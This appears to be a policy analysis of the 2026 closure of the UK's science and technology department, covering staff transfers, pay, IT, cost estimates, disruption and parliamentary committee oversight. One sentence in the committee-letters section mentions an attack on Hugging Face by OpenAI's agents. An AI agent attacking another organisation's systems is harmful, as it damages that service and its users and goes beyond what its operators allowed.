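DSIT's accounts for 2025–26 are probably its last. Under the government's accounting rules, departments that gain a function generally report it as though they had always had it, and adjust the previous year's figures to match. This makes it easier to compare figures over time within BIST or DCMS, but it will be harder to work out what DSIT would have cost in 2026–27 if it had survived.

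### Staff

DSIT's core staff work for the Crown, so moving to another department does not by itself end their employment, and they normally keep their existing pay and conditions at first.

Staff waited some weeks to learn where they would go. The press obtained a list showing how DSIT's teams would be divided, but by 3 August the Government had not confirmed it. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons committee that oversaw DSIT, wrote that this worried her committee and "the thousands of civil servants affected", according to Civil Service World.

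DSIT had reorganised itself only that spring. Its accounts list the six groups it had from 1 April, which give a fair idea of how easily the department could be split up.

| DSIT group from April 2026 | Likely destination |
|---|---|
| Growth, Science and International | Mostly BIST |
| Emerging Technology and AI | BIST and the Cabinet Office |
| Digital Foundations | Mostly DCMS |
| GDS Digital Products | DCMS |
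| GDS Digital Transformation | Mostly DCMS |
| Chief Operating Officer | All three |

The GDS product group could move almost intact. The emerging technology group had to divide, because quantum computing went to BIST and AISI went to the Cabinet Office. The chief operating officer's group was the hardest to divide, because its staff served all the other groups. A finance official might have spent half the week on UKRI and the rest on GDS. Splitting that post would not match what either BIST or DCMS needs, and both already have finance teams.

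This probably explains why corporate functions were on the unfinished list in September. It also means that corporate staff, who had to organise everyone else's move, were among the last to learn about their own.

Two small parts of DSIT, the Government Office for Science and the Regulatory Horizons Council, already worked independently. The first supports the government chief scientific adviser, and the second advises on how to regulate new technology. They were easier to separate than most other parts, but they still need a department to provide staff and pay their costs.

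### Pay, buildings and computers

Departments set the pay of most of their staff, those below the senior civil service, so officials at the same grade in different departments can earn different amounts. After a merger, they may work side by side. The merged department rarely tries to cut the higher salaries. It can raise the lower ones, which is expensive, or leave the difference alone, which causes resentment and possibly a claim for equal pay.

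The Government has apparently not announced a common pay scale for any of the three departments. That is unsurprising after less than five months. DSIT took two and a half years after it opened, until September 2025, to replace its inherited whistleblowing policies with a single one, and pay is much harder to agree on.

Byrne asked Reynolds where BIST would have its headquarters and whether it would open new regional offices. DSIT had its headquarters at 22 Whitehall, ran several regional offices and was planning a Manchester Digital Campus for thousands of digital and technology civil servants. Burnham has good reason to keep that plan, since he has put a second prime ministerial office in Manchester, but the civil servants due to move to the campus now work for more than one department.

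Replacing staff computers may take the longest. Laura Gilbert used to run the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which Starmer moved to DSIT with GDS. According to Computer Weekly, she complained that the people affected by that move had "finally transitioned to new laptops" in the same week that Burnham announced the next one. If she is right, replacing their laptops took almost two years.

Connecting IT systems is a bigger job than providing laptops, because each department has its own email system, document store and security rules. Until the systems are connected, staff in a merged team may be unable to open each other's files or see each other's calendars. Officials who handle sensitive material also need more checks. GDS's engineers could presumably do some of this work, but it would take them away from public services.

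### What the move might cost

The Institute for Government estimates that creating a new department costs £15 million or more in direct spending, on things such as IT and offices, and up to £34 million in lost productivity. The second figure is the value of work that people do not do because they are learning new systems or finding out who can approve a decision. It is not money the government spends, and it depends heavily on how much slower people are assumed to work, and for how long.

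Neither figure fits DSIT's closure exactly, because Burnham did not have to set up a new science department, but three departments had to absorb staff at once. Both figures are several years old, so the same disruption would cost more today.

DSIT has 3,831 core staff. If each costs an assumed £80,000 a year, including pension and national insurance contributions, a year of their work costs about £306 million. On this rough calculation, lost productivity would cost the following amounts.

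| Fall in output | If it lasts three months | If it lasts twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | £8 million | £31 million |
| 20 per cent | £15 million | £61 million |

The Institute's £34 million equals about 11 per cent of DSIT's staff costs, or just under six weeks' work from every official. That seems plausible for people who have changed departments, but would be high for a GDS team that moved with the same manager and project.

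Direct costs are harder to estimate. The three departments might spend £15 million between them, which is what one new department would need, or £15 million each, for a total of £45 million. Adding the smallest productivity loss to the lower total and the largest to the higher gives a one-off cost of between £23 million and £106 million.

The upper figure of £106 million is almost a tenth of DSIT's day-to-day spending in 2025–26, which was £1.1 billion. It is 0.6 per cent of DSIT's planned spending for 2026–27, but that comparison is less fair because most of the planned spending was research funding, which departments generally cannot use to pay for a reorganisation.

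Pay could add more, because a salary increase recurs every year. Raising the salaries of all 3,831 staff by £1,000 would cost about £5 million a year with employer contributions. Closing a £5,000 pay gap for all of them would cost £26 million a year, or just over £100 million in four years. Some officials would probably need a smaller increase or none, but the calculation leaves out existing staff at BIST and DCMS, who might be the ones with lower pay.

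Closing DSIT would cost about £210 million over four years on the highest assumptions, so Dunlop's warning of hundreds of millions of pounds is possible but near the top of the range. A cost in the tens of millions looks more likely. The Government has apparently not published its own estimate of the costs or savings.

### Three months or a year of disruption

In July, a digital policy consultant did not expect to get anything done until September or October. Lord Tarassenko and Ian Hogarth expected the disruption to last about a year.

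The shorter forecast was roughly right about ministers' public work. The Government appointed the AI Taskforce's director general in August. The Lords began examining the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in detail on 1 September, as planned, and Nandy announced her plans on nude images a week later. By early October Burnham was promising money for research clusters. DCMS met its Christmas deadline for the regulations on social media.

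These were mostly priorities that had a minister's attention or a date in the parliamentary calendar. Officials tend to protect such work during a reorganisation and let other work wait. Less prominent work probably suffered more, but there are few public records of delayed consultations or meetings that were never arranged.

The administrative work was not finished in three months. Some budget figures were still under negotiation after the end of October. At the end of November, AISI's website still described the institute as part of DSIT, which suggests that staff had more urgent things to do.

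The one-year forecast cannot be judged until July 2027, but experience suggests it may be optimistic for GDS. Trendall reports that in June 2026 Onwurah's committee was still blaming delays in digital government partly on the July 2024 move. Those delays also had other causes, including changes in ministers' priorities, so the committee's finding does not show that recovering from a move always takes two years.

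The effect on morale will be hard to measure from staff surveys unless the Government publishes the results by team. DSIT's last engagement score was 58 per cent, but its former officials will now be counted in the results of three departments, along with colleagues who did not move.

### Letters from select committees

MPs were away for most of the first six weeks, so they put their questions in writing. Byrne sent the first letter from the Commons on 22 July, asking Reynolds to list BIST's policy areas, teams and ministers, including any ministers it shared with other departments. He also asked that BIST keep providing an Estimates memorandum, a plain-language explanation of what a department's budget is for. He said Parliament needed this information "at the earliest possible opportunity".

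On 2 September, the Lords Science and Technology Committee published a letter from Lord Mair with its own questions for Reynolds, *Letter from Lord Mair to Rt Hon. Jonathan Reynolds MP* (2026). Its file name is dated 22 July, the same day as Byrne's letter.

Onwurah wrote to Reynolds, Nandy and Haigh on 3 August, according to UK Parliament's *Correspondence from Chair to Cabinet Office* (2026). Her letter was more about staff and ministers than money. She asked for dates for the teams' moves and the ministerial portfolios. She also asked whether the list of teams in the press was accurate and, if not, when ministers would confirm the details.

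Besides warning about overloaded departments, she had said that the closure would take time away from policy in fast-moving fields. To show why it mattered who was responsible, she pointed to two problems from that summer, the threat to the Jodrell Bank observatory and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Before July she could have asked a single secretary of state about both, but now the observatory was a matter for BIST and the attack was mainly one for the Cabinet Office and DCMS.

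Her deadline was 21 August. The three secretaries of state replied in a joint letter on 8 September, eighteen days late but in time for the committee's hearing the following week. They clarified that the Cabinet Office leads on overall AI strategy, while BIST is responsible for AI policy on growth, innovation and infrastructure. They promised a decision on the remaining policy areas and corporate functions by the end of September.

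The Government has apparently not published a list of where every team went. MPs could use one to check the overloading claim by comparing each department's new duties with the staff it received. Without it, the evidence is mixed. DCMS has kept its most prominent projects on schedule, but that is weak evidence of the capacity of its smaller teams.

On 15 September the committee heard from six witnesses in three pairs, according to its notice of the hearing. Simon Kaye of the think tank Re:State and Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government spoke about the organisation of government. Alicia Greated and Paul Nurse spoke about research. Laura Gilbert and the Startup Coalition's Dom Hallas spoke about AI and technology companies.

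None of the six witnesses was a minister or an official, so the committee could use the hearing to test the reasoning behind the closure but not to establish how far the transfer had got. Several of them or their organisations had criticised the change in July. The committee had a chance to question the people in charge on 21 October, when Chris McDonald and Alexandra Jones of BIST gave evidence about research funding.

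### Which committee examines what

Most Commons select committees follow a department, so closing DSIT left one without its main subject. The Commons was due to change its rules on 14 September. The Business and Trade Committee became the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which leads on BIST and its public bodies. Onwurah's committee became the Science and Technology Committee, and its official remit covers only the Government Office for Science, according to Research Agenda.

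MPs used this solution in 2009, when the innovation and universities department closed. They converted the department's committee into a Science and Technology Committee to examine the same office, according to the Hansard Society. The committee kept that role until Sunak created DSIT.

The narrow remit mostly serves to keep a science committee in existence. The Government Office for Science advises ministers on almost any subject with a scientific side, so the committee has a reason to examine most of those subjects. Onwurah had already received assurances that the committee's work would continue, and BIST's willingness to send a minister in October suggests the department accepts this.

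| Work that DSIT used to do | Department now | Commons committee with the main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding, UKRI, space | BIST | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| AI in business, computing infrastructure | BIST | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| Online safety, telecoms | DCMS | The culture committee |
| GDS, digital identity, cyber security | DCMS | The culture committee |
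| AI strategy, AISI | Cabinet Office | Probably the committee on public administration |
| Government Office for Science | Not named in the fact sheet | Science and Technology |

The committee with the most experience of DSIT's work now has the main responsibility for very little of it. Byrne's committee has to examine a research budget larger than its old department's entire budget, while still covering trade, company law and employment rights. The culture committee must question ministers about GDS's technology while the BBC's Charter is up for renewal.

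The division of responsibility between committees is unclear for AISI. It belongs to the Cabinet Office, but Byrne's committee asked it for evidence and published a report on AI safety in November. Committees can inquire into subjects that another committee also covers, and ministers usually co-operate. Two committees could question AISI about the same models while none asks GDS about an old payments system. The Public Accounts Committee can examine any department's spending, but usually does so after the money has been spent.
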